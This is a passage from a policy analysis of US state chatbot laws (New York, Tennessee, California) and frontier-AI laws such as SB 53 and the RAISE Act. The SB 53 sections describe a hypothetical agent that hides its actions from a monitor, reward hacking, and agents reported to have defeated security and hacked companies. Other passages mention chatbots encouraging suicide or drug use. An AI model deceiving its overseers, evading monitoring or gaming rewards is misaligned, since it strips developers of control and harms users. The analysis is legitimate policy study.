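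The privacy committee's staff answer the free-speech objection by arguing that a chatbot's replies may not express anyone's message, because programmers don't write the rules that a neural network follows and can be surprised by what it says. The staff quote the law professor Cass Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped." This argument is strongest when nobody chose what the chatbot said. A company that deliberately tuned its chatbot to flatter children is easier to blame, but it also has a better claim that the flattery is its own speech.

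## New York's 2026 law and Tennessee's bill: human-likeness as the hazard

Adam's Law requires operators to look for risks to children and reduce them. New York's legislators instead listed twelve things a chatbot may not do with users under 18. Seven of these concern how human the chatbot seems, regardless of the advice it gives. In Tennessee, a bill filed in December 2025 would have made it a felony to train an AI system to act as a companion. The drafters in both states treated the imitation of a mind as a danger in itself.

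Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the New York bill with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reported that the Senate passed it unanimously, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the Assembly did the same the next day. More than 300 mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, and The Tech Oversight Project (2026) stressed that the industry hadn't written it. The list is therefore better evidence of what regulators and child-safety advocates fear than are the clauses that Nebraska and Idaho share with Oregon.

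### The twelve features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is a person or character who is human, is alive or has human emotions, and from misleading minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The chatbot also may not make emotional appeals, or present an opinion as its own even if the child asks for one. The law appears to forbid a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history student too, because it would be presenting itself as a human character.

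Other clauses restrict how the chatbot relates to the user. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user or is an authority figure to them, so a program that calls itself "your maths tutor" may be in breach. It may not bring up the user's emotions except in direct response to what they wrote. It also may not use anything personal that the user revealed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a girl mentions her parents' divorce on Monday, the chatbot may not use that information on Tuesday. The attorney general can extend these restrictions to other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

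The law also bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. The attorney general can therefore argue that the ban covers agreement as well as praise. Washington's law and Adam's Law mostly leave out agreement.

The remaining four features mostly resemble bans in other states. The chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse. It may not encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help, or produce sexually explicit material. It also may not generate outputs that put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails. That clause comes closest to a commercial explanation of the harm, but it might not apply to the worst products, because a chatbot with no guardrails has none to override.

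Washington, Oregon and Georgia require operators to take "reasonable measures" against many of the behaviours they list. New York's law has no such qualification, so an operator whose filters are carefully built but fail once may have broken it, unless a court decides that one stray sentence isn't a "design feature".

### Why imitation would be dangerous

When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Hochul said a chatbot had actively encouraged him. The ban on promoting suicide would address that case by itself. The clauses on imitation need a further argument, roughly that a child confides in something that seems to care and then gives its suggestions more weight than a search engine's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one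 recurring complaint in the lawsuits against chatbot companies is that human-like features create emotional dependency.

Melinda Person, president of the state's teachers' union, gave a different reason. She said children deserve to build "real human connections without technology getting in the way" (quoted in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). If a chatbot does harm by taking a friend's place, making its advice safer won't prevent that harm.

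### What legislators removed

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), introduced in January, went further than the later one and would have stopped chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to refer to themselves. Jon Pincus had asked Washington's legislators for much the same thing. The ban is the most consistent application of the idea that human-likeness is the hazard, because "I" is probably the most common sign of a mind in a chatbot's output. It would also have made almost every chatbot sound odd, and legislators dropped it.

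They also widened the ban on flattery, which in the January text applied only when the chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety. The final law's list of harmful subjects is narrower because it drops serious physical harm to other people, which New York's 2025 law also omits.

The January bill would also have let injured users sue a chatbot's developer as well as its operator. If a child harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. Families would not have had to prove causation, which is the hardest part of such a case. Under the enacted law, only the attorney general can bring a case, and the duties fall on operators.

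Legislators renamed the regulated products from "advanced chatbots" to "covered AI companions" but kept almost the same definition. The Business Council of New York State had objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the definition covered homework tools, language-learning apps and accessibility software, and that none of these poses the dangers of a companion. The final law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other subjects. Many homework helpers can, so they don't qualify for this exemption.

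### Age checks and penalties

The restrictions protect users whom the operator actually knows to be minors. A similar test in SB 243 and much of Washington's law lets an operator avoid duties by never asking a user's age. New York's legislators closed that gap by letting operators offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. An operator that doesn't check ages can't offer these features to anyone, including adults.

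The approved methods come from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's 2024 law on social media feeds. Its rules take effect on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after the chatbot law. Until then, operators must use a method that reasonably guards against cheating. They may accept a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. They must offer a choice of methods, at least one of which either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information right after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

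NetChoice sued on 23 November to block the social media rules, arguing in part that they burden adults' privacy, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). If NetChoice wins, chatbot operators would still have to meet the temporary standard, but NetChoice could make much the same argument against it.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, refunds, and the profits a company made from breaking the law. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A developer could lose an entire model this way, but the order depends on how the company got its data, not on how the model behaves. A clingy chatbot trained on lawful data would not be destroyed, though the operator would have to stop that behavior toward minors.

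### Tennessee's felony

Tennessee's bill would have applied earlier, at the training stage. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), sponsored by Senator Becky Massey with a House companion, HB 1455, would have made it a crime to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" for any of eight purposes. Four were encouraging suicide, encouraging homicide, posing as a licensed health professional, and encouraging people to cut themselves off from their families or hand over financial details. The other four concerned human-likeness or emotional closeness: giving emotional support, acting as a companion, behaving so much like a sentient human that someone might want to be friends with the AI, and simulating a human's appearance, voice or mannerisms.

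Each of these would have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. A developer who trained a chatbot to comfort lonely people would have faced the same charge as one who trained it to encourage murder. The ban had no age limit, so it would also have applied to companion chatbots that adults had chosen for themselves. The National Law Review warned that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot.

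The drafting made this worse, because the exemptions in Massey's bill may have had no effect. The bill copied California's definition of a companion chatbot almost word for word, including its exemptions for customer service, video games and smart speakers. But the offence applied to training any "artificial intelligence", with chatbots as only one example. A company that trained a navigation app to speak in a natural human voice could have been committing a felony.

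Injured people could also have sued for their actual damages or $150,000, plus punitive damages. A court could have shut the system down until the company corrected it, and could have ordered the company to retrain it. Ordering retraining makes sense only if the fault is in the model and more training can remove it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended the bill with amendments on 24 March (Bill Sponsor's *Tennessee Senate Bill 1493*). On 23 April both chambers replaced the bill's whole text with a requirement for a study. The Senate first proposed a new advisory council on AI, then accepted a House version that gave the work to TACIR, the state's commission on intergovernmental relations (LegiList's *SB 1493*). That requirement became law on 22 May, and the report is due by 31 January 2027 (FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*).

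TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) describes what happened to the session's other chatbot bills. A bill that would have kept chatbots that could encourage harm away from minors also became a study. The only chatbot bill to pass with its rules intact forbids chatbots to present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Tennessee's legislators therefore restricted one kind of imitation, claiming a false credential, and postponed a decision on the rest. The felony bill is good evidence of what its sponsors feared, but much weaker evidence of what their colleagues feared.

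### Rules on outputs and rules on training

New York's law regulates what a chatbot says to a child, while Tennessee's bill would have regulated what a developer was trying to make. This difference affects who is responsible.

| Case | New York's law | Tennessee's bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm rents a general model and instructs it to act as a 15-year-old's girlfriend | The firm is liable | Probably no offence by the firm, which trained nothing |
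| A developer trains a model to comfort lonely adults, and the operator checks ages | No violation | Felony |
| Tuning on ratings produces a chatbot that tells users it missed them, though nobody wanted this | The operator is liable if a minor gets such a message | Probably no offence |
| A developer trains a chatbot to declare love, and a filter blocks this for minors | No violation if the filter works | Felony |

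A rule on outputs is easier to enforce because an investigator can open the app, pose as a 14-year-old and read the replies, without having to find out why the chatbot produced them. But an operator can comply by adding a filter or a line of hidden instructions, which leaves the model's tendencies in place. These safeguards may weaken in a long conversation, and then the tendencies reappear in its replies.

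Tennessee's bill regulates training, where a chatbot's human-like behavior originates, but "knowingly" is hard to apply there. Every developer of a large language model knows that it will be able to imitate a human, because it learns from human writing. If that knowledge is enough, almost every developer would be guilty. The bill could instead require that the developer intended the imitation, but then it would miss habits that tuning produces by accident. Tuning on users' preferences could easily produce a relationship-seeking chatbot this way, since people in Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues' trials preferred chatbots that were moderately so.

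TACIR's staff seem aware of this difficulty. They note in their plan that developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond and that safeguards sometimes fail without anyone trying to defeat them. A criminal law that punishes knowing misconduct is poorly suited to such unforeseen faults. The staff also ask the researchers to determine how the risks arise "from the nature of AI models" and from how people use them.

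### Does human-likeness cause attachment?

If human-likeness is the hazard, adding human-like cues to a chatbot should increase attachment or some other harm. The experiments support this for some cues but not for others.

The evidence is strongest for emotional appeals. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, guilt and similar tactics kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, but apparently not by making them fonder of the chatbot.

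Fang and colleagues' trial found no significant effect of voice compared with text, but its light users may not resemble a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for hours.

Kirk and colleagues found that moderate warmth in a chatbot creates more attachment than extreme warmth. This is the best argument for the length of New York's list, which includes subtler cues such as expressing opinions, remembering what users have confided and asking unprompted questions about their feelings. But the trials varied the chatbot's manner as a whole, so they can't show which of these cues matter.

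People can also become attached to things that barely imitate a human. Knox and colleagues recall the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet from the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it. Nobody could mistake the toy for a human, but its death distressed children, probably because it had depended on their care. This suggests that a chatbot's claims to need the user may be more dangerous than its resemblance to a person.

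Knox and colleagues reproduce an edited post by a Replika user that suggests the same. The user knew the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk, partly because it had said it would be alone. A ban on such appeals might have helped, although New York's law wouldn't apply if the user was an adult.

### Where ordinary conversation ends

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as Levy reported. If a student asks which of two opening sentences is better, the law forbids the chatbot from answering "I think the second", because that frames an opinion as its own. It probably allows "The second is clearer", which gives the same advice. The student may trust the impersonal answer more, because it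 sounds like a fact.

The rule on emotions could do more damage. Suppose a user who wants a recipe mentions sleeping badly. The support workers in Peart and colleagues' experiment expected a chatbot to respond to such signs of distress, but a New York operator might worry that doing so goes "beyond a direct response" to the recipe request. The operator could argue that the remark was part of the user's message, though a cautious company may prefer that the chatbot stick to the recipe.

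The rule on memory has no exception for safety. If a child talks about suicide in one session and, like Sewell Setzer, about coming home in the next, the companion can't use the first conversation to interpret the second. An operator could argue that a separate crisis detector isn't a feature of the companion, and New York's 2025 law still requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. Writing for a technology trade group, Sepe (2026) said in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that the bill conflicts with that earlier law. A short exception for detecting danger would remove at least this conflict.

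Sepe also argued that vague definitions would discourage AI products that benefit young people. The loss could be considerable. Yanes cites a RAND study in which 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Some of them presumably felt better because the chatbot seemed to understand them, an impression that New York's list makes harder to create. Tennessee's bill would have made it a crime to train a chatbot to give such support.

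Supporters of New York's law think companies have had their chance. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called offering these features to children "reckless endangerment". Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. Sepe wanted the law to protect only children under 13, which would have excluded Raine (16), Setzer (14) and Juliana Peralta (13).

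Parts of the text address these concerns. A chatbot may still respond directly to feelings a child brings up, so it can tell a boy that his week sounds exhausting, as long as it doesn't claim to be worried about him. This preserves much of what makes people feel heard. The attorney general can write rules to clarify the vague terms, as Colorado's has tried to do, but can also add to the list of forbidden features, which makes it less predictable for companies.

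### Telling children that a chatbot has no feelings

A clause in New York's law treats it as settled that chatbots are not sentient. The State Senate added the clause when it amended the January bill. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings, and Knox and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether an AI companion gets anything out of a relationship.

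If a 12-year-old asks a chatbot whether it is sad, the law bars it from answering yes. "Nobody knows for certain" may be the most accurate answer, but allowing it would be risky for the operator. The test is whether an output has a tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", and such a child could hear uncertainty as a yes. (Adam's Law, by contrast, judges severe emotional harm by its effect on a reasonable child.) The law doesn't require the chatbot to volunteer a denial, but with $25,000 at stake, operators will probably make it deny having feelings whenever a child asks. Some may do the same for adults because it is simpler to apply one rule to everyone.

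This loses less information than it might seem to. A chatbot's sentences about feelings come from its training text and tuning, so neither "I'm sad" nor "I have no feelings" is good evidence about whether it has feelings. The fixed answer would become a bigger problem if researchers found a better way to investigate chatbot feelings and got an unexpected result, because the legislature would have to change the law before chatbots could tell children about it.

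In *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, Tennessee House Republicans promoted a bill stating that AI is neither a "person" nor "life". The bill was partly a response to the suicides of people who had become attached to chatbots. Its definition could prevent someone from claiming legal rights for a machine, but it wouldn't change what chatbots say to lonely teenagers.

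Supporters of New York's clause can reasonably reply that a young child needs a clear answer more than a philosophically careful one. A child who believes the chatbot suffers when they leave has a reason to stay. But a narrower rule could address this, like the one already in Washington's law, which targets simulated distress when a minor tries to leave and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a chatbot can feel.

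## California and New York laws on catastrophic risk: a second model in the same legislatures

None of the chatbot laws deals directly with an AI system that works against the company that built it, a failure that worries many alignment researchers. California's legislators had probably heard of this failure when they left it out of SB 243. SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks earlier, on 29 September 2025, requires developers to tell the state about certain cases in which a model deceives them.

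### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. Its threshold is more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) in training, including any later tuning by the developer. Some of the law's duties apply to every developer of such a model, but most apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

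The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
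- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage these risks. The framework must also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. The law doesn't set a safety standard, but a company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

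Governor Hochul signed New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, is the same as SB 53's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident, 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the state's ban on "unsafe" chatbot features for minors.

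### Two meanings of deception

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Suppose a company's AI agent is writing software while a second program monitors it, and the agent disguises its actions so that the monitor misses them. An engineer notices and shuts the agent down before anyone is hurt. If the episode shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, the company must report it.

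The disclosure laws of Utah and Maine address a customer's false belief that a chatbot is human, which a label can correct. Under SB 53, the company holds the false belief, and a label would not help because the company already knows it is dealing with an AI. It needs better monitoring, and the state needs to be told when that monitoring has failed.

The obvious weakness is that a developer can report only the deception it discovers. The law also exempts tests designed to elicit deception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, cites several experiments on deceptive models as evidence, but a company that got the same result in an exempt test wouldn't have to tell the state.

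Deception mattered less to the same committee's staff when they analyzed SB 243. TechNet and its allies argued that California already had a law against deceptive bots. In the California Legislature's July 2025 analysis of the bill, staff replied that the concern was also "emotional entanglement", which can harm people who know they are talking to software.

### Victims, evidence and remedies

The two California laws also differ in most other parts of their risk models.

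| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main victim | A user in crisis, or a child | More than 50 people, or property worth over $1 billion |
| Evidence that staff cited | Deaths, lawsuits and news reports, with some research | Experiments and expert warnings |
| Who has the duties | The operator | The developer |
| Main remedy | Notices and a crisis protocol | Published frameworks and incident reports |
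| Who can sue | Injured individuals | The attorney general, or whistleblowers over retaliation |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harm in the chatbot lawsuits, because the harm must come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides in sixty separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. The law's list of critical safety incidents excludes such cases less clearly, because it includes "loss of control" that causes even one death, and the law doesn't define that term. The term usually means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. A lawyer could argue that it also covers a chatbot that encourages a suicide despite its developer's efforts to prevent this, though the drafters probably didn't have that in mind.

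Legislators accepted weaker evidence for the larger harm. Committee staff conceded that experts disagree considerably about the danger of rogue AI, partly because there is little evidence. They quoted the International AI Safety Report, by nearly 100 experts, which says that early rules might prove unnecessary but waiting could make the harm impossible to prevent. SB 53 is a reasonable response to this dilemma because it mainly requires companies to produce information, which will be useful even if the worst fears turn out to be wrong.

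The two kinds of law can place duties on different companies for the same product. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company isn't a frontier developer under the RAISE Act if it only builds applications on other companies' models. If a start-up sells a companion chatbot built on another company's frontier model, New York's chatbot laws apply to the start-up and the RAISE Act applies to its supplier. A company that both trains a model and offers it to the public can be covered by both kinds of law.

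SB 53 is also clearer about causes than SB 243, which leaves open whether an AI system can become dangerous without anyone intending it. In SB 53, the legislature recognized that it can, attributing catastrophic risk to "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and including loss of control among the examples.

### The same committee, and often the same people

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064 and co-wrote Adam's Law. She also chaired the Assembly privacy committee when it considered both 2025 bills, although a colleague stood in for her at the SB 243 hearing. Committee staff member John Bennett prepared the analyses of both bills, two months apart, and both cite the same 2023 paper on sycophancy by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues.

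Bennett's two analyses presented sycophancy to legislators first as a danger to a vulnerable user and then as a danger to democracy. In the July analysis of SB 243, he attributed it to training that rewards pleasing the user in the short term. He cited an experiment in which a chatbot told Pedro, a fictional taxi driver trying to quit methamphetamine, that he needed "a small hit" to get through the week. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of SB 53, he listed flattering companion chatbots under malicious uses. He warned that if many people form close bonds with them, the few who control them could sway much of the population.

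The September analysis also describes reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. In a boat-racing video game, an AI learned to circle a harbour, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning. Bennett used this example to explain loss of control. He didn't connect it to the chatbot that encouraged Pedro, although in both cases training had rewarded the wrong thing.

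The votes on the two bills were also similar, as LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) show.

| Vote in 2025 | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee, 8 April | 12–0 | 13–0 |
| Senate, first vote | 28–5 | 37–0 |
| Assembly | 59–1 | 59–7 |
| Senate, final vote | 33–3 | 29–8 |

The 37–0 vote is weak evidence of concern about catastrophes because it took place in May, before Newsom's working group on frontier models published the June expert report on which SB 53's transparency rules are based. By September, SB 53 still had few opponents, but more than SB 243 in both chambers.

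The authors supported each other's bills. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for SB 243, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and two of his co-authors voted for an early version of SB 53 in committee.

Newsom also treated the two subjects similarly. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and much stricter bill, which would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the remedy, as he did a year later with AB 1064. Each veto led to a milder law the following year.

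In New York, Alex Bores sponsored both the RAISE Act and the 2026 chatbot bill in the Assembly. According to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, while Kristen Gonzalez sponsored the chatbot bill. Governor Hochul signed both bills.

### Who brought the ideas

The bills' promoters differed more than the legislators who voted on them. The Senate floor analysis of California's *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Much of the bill's content came from the working group, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues. The group's report warned that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", and committee staff quoted this to explain why developers should report on models in internal use.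 The bill's supporters included Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which both do alignment research.

Anthropic also supported SB 53. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Google later made a similar argument for Nebraska's chatbot bill. But Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

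Padilla's office is the listed source of SB 243. StateScoop (2025) reported that Megan Garcia and the head of the Transparency Coalition joined him when he promoted the bill at the Capitol in July 2025. Its supporters that month were mostly paediatricians, child psychiatrists and technology watchdogs, and included no alignment research group. However, two children's advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, backed the catastrophic-risk bill SB 53.

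Industry pressure affected both bills. Amendments to SB 53 removed its independent audits, cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed its protection for contractors who report dangers. Committee staff wrote that these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. SB 243 lost its audits in the same session, so the absence of audits from both laws is weak evidence of whether legislators thought they were useful.

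### Three states against fifteen

Frontier laws have spread much less than chatbot laws. By October 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had enacted one, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. At least fifteen states had chatbot laws by then. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July. Its drafters had modelled it on California's and New York's laws, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

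The count probably exaggerates the difference in concern. Few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and many AI companies are based in California, so a fourth or fifth state adds little by requiring the same documents. A chatbot law gives a state more, such as the power to sue when a local child is hurt. Still, a legislator in Idaho or Nebraska could have voted on chatbots without having to consider a model that deceives its developer, so the California record is poor evidence of what legislators elsewhere know.

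### Two models, or two sets of advisers?

One explanation for the two kinds of law is that legislators hold two separate models of AI risk, seeing a chatbot as a consumer product that can hurt a child and a frontier model as something closer to a hazardous industrial plant. Another is that most legislators have no settled model of either, and voted for both kinds of bill because specialists brought them one about catastrophe and constituents complained to them about chatbots.

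The second explanation fits the origins of SB 53 well. The expert report contained the bill's most distinctive ideas before they were written into its transparency rules, and a senator could support the bill without a personal view on whether models will deceive their developers. The explanation fits SB 243 less well. Garcia's son lived in Florida, so she wasn't a constituent of anyone in Sacramento, and her lawsuit already contained a theory of what had gone wrong. Specialists contributed too, including the researchers whose papers Bennett cited.

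For Bauer-Kahan and Bores, the first explanation is more plausible, because both worked closely on both kinds of law. They may even have begun to combine the two models. Bauer-Kahan co-wrote Adam's Law a year after SB 53. Much like SB 53, it includes risk assessments before release and a way to report dangers, but it addresses harm to children. It also includes the audits that were dropped from SB 53. The similarity doesn't prove that she borrowed from SB 53, since product safety laws often use the same tools. Most of the 59 Assembly members who voted for each bill left no comparable record, so the second explanation is the safer guess for them.

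Events in 2026 made the distinction between specialists' and constituents' concerns less clear. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, Newsom described AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He wrote that this had led "many Americans" to call for slower development and stricter rules. That is a politician's account of public opinion, but it suggests he now expected voters to care about more than chatbots and children.

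The order also exposed a gap in SB 53. Legislators had narrowed some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, so an agent that escapes and hacks another company may not qualify if nobody is injured and the damage stays below the catastrophic threshold. Newsom asked for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition. He also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this idea was in the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

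The resulting recommendations go well beyond transparency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state set safety standards, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Legislators would have to pass most of these measures, and they would be voting after real incidents, as they did with chatbots, instead of relying mainly on experiments and expert warnings.

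## The risk models side by side, and what else could explain them

State chatbot laws contain six main accounts of how a chatbot can harm someone. Most laws combine several, so the table pairs each account with a law that relies on it heavily.

| Threat model | Victim | Cause | Party at fault | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | A customer who thinks a human is answering | The business doesn't disclose the machine | The business | A label | Maine's LD 1727 |
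| Missed crisis | A user who talks about suicide or self-harm | The chatbot misses the distress or adds to it | An operator without a working protocol | Detection and referral | New York's 2025 law |
| Bad advice | A patient who can't judge the quality of care | The chatbot lacks a clinician's competence | The company that offers it as therapy | A ban (in Utah, conditions and testing) | Illinois's HB 1806 |
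| Engineered dependence | A child who finds it hard to stop | Techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | The operator | Reasonable measures against those techniques | Washington's HB 2225 |
| Sycophancy | A child whose mistakes the chatbot endorses | Tuning on ratings, and a commercial reason to keep the result | The operator | Risk assessments, audits and limits on flattery | California's Adam's Law |
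| Human-likeness | A child who confides in an imitation of a mind | The imitation itself | The operator | A ban on listed features | New York's 2026 law |

The sycophancy row follows the explanation that California's committee staff gave, which the enacted law adopts only in part.

Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study. The resulting report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), associates emotional harm with four design features: sycophancy, humanlike traits, prolonged conversations, and weak ways of ending them. These features largely match the last three rows. The report also acknowledges little evidence that they cause harm across the population.

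### What the laws require, in numbers

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve companion chatbot laws enacted by September 2026 require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten of them, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, also impose special duties towards minors. Adam's Law and New York's second law, both signed since then, bring the total to fourteen in the same twelve states. Both protect minors, so Rhode Island is now the only one of the twelve states without such duties.

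Crisis protocols differ in what they cover. According to MultiState, those in Connecticut and Rhode Island extend to users who talk about harming other people, and those in Georgia and Washington extend to self-harm related to eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to do more when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis.

At least seven of the fourteen laws restrict engagement optimisation in some way: those of Colorado, Hawaii, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, and the two from the autumn. Fewer laws address sycophancy. The Future of Privacy Forum's August tracker marks only Washington's, out of sixteen enacted chatbot laws, as addressing it. New York's second law has since banned it by name.

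States rarely require anyone to find out whether a chatbot is harmful. Adam's Law requires independent audits, but neither audits nor testing is among the four principles that Tobey and colleagues found in the twelve earlier laws. States that address testing mostly encourage it rather than require it. Utah's therapy law offers a legal defence to companies that test, and Colorado's draft rules would count testing in an operator's favour.

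### What they share and where they part

Nearly all these laws address harms that a company's choices cause to an identifiable person in a conversation, and that people can see afterwards, for example in the chat log. Such harms are easy to legislate against because an investigator can find the victim, the message and the company. This focus leaves out some harms that are spread across many people. If a chatbot nudged ten million users slightly towards the same opinion, no single log would look alarming and no user would have much of a complaint.

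The laws differ in whether they regulate outputs or design. New York's 2026 law mostly lists forbidden outputs, while Adam's Law forbids certain outputs and also requires risk assessments. JCOTS recommends rules on design features over rules on content.

They also differ in whom they protect. Crisis protocols generally cover users of every age, while most limits on manipulation cover only minors. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults and minors, and limited scientific evidence about minors in particular. It therefore recommends protecting everyone from the most extreme harms. It also sees no meaningful policy distinction between a companion chatbot and a general one that people use for company.

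Finally, the laws differ in how much harm must occur before a company faces legal consequences. A company can breach Connecticut's capability standard before anyone is hurt, whereas Adam's Law allows some remaining risk, and a child who sues under it must show actual harm.

### Red states and blue states

Legislators in both parties are concerned about chatbots. Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* reported bipartisan bills in at least 29 states and called chatbots the top category of state AI legislation for 2026. Of the sixteen enacted laws in the tracker, eight had Democratic lead sponsors, four had Republican lead sponsors, and four came from committees or a budget bill.

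Many of the details don't divide by party either. Republican-led Georgia and Iowa require a notice every three hours for all users, as do Democratic-led Colorado, New York and Rhode Island. Idaho and Nebraska require three-hour notices only for minors, as do California and Oregon. Colorado and Connecticut also share their broad definition of a chatbot with Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

The parties differ more over enforcement. Republican-led states tend to rely on attorneys general, while Democratic-led states are more open to private lawsuits. The most demanding civil rules (Connecticut's capability standard, California's audits and New York's list of banned features) all come from Democratic-led states. Some Republicans have turned to criminal law instead. Tennessee's felony bill goes furthest, but New Hampshire enacted a milder, Republican-sponsored version that treats a chatbot rather like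 an adult who is a bad influence. According to the ABA Journal, the state's child endangerment laws now prohibit chatbots from encouraging a child towards self-harm, violence, drugs or sexually explicit conduct.

The two parties therefore seem to largely agree on the harm and to disagree mainly about who should punish it. *Patchwork or Consensus*, the Institute for Family Studies' broader review of state AI laws, likewise found no sign of the dire "patchwork" that the Trump administration describes.

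Public opinion about regulation doesn't predict which states act. In a 50-state survey reported by Northeastern Global News, attitudes didn't divide states along the usual partisan lines, and people in New York and Tennessee were the most worried about government overreach. But New York's legislators passed the longest list of forbidden chatbot features in the country.

### How much the deaths explain

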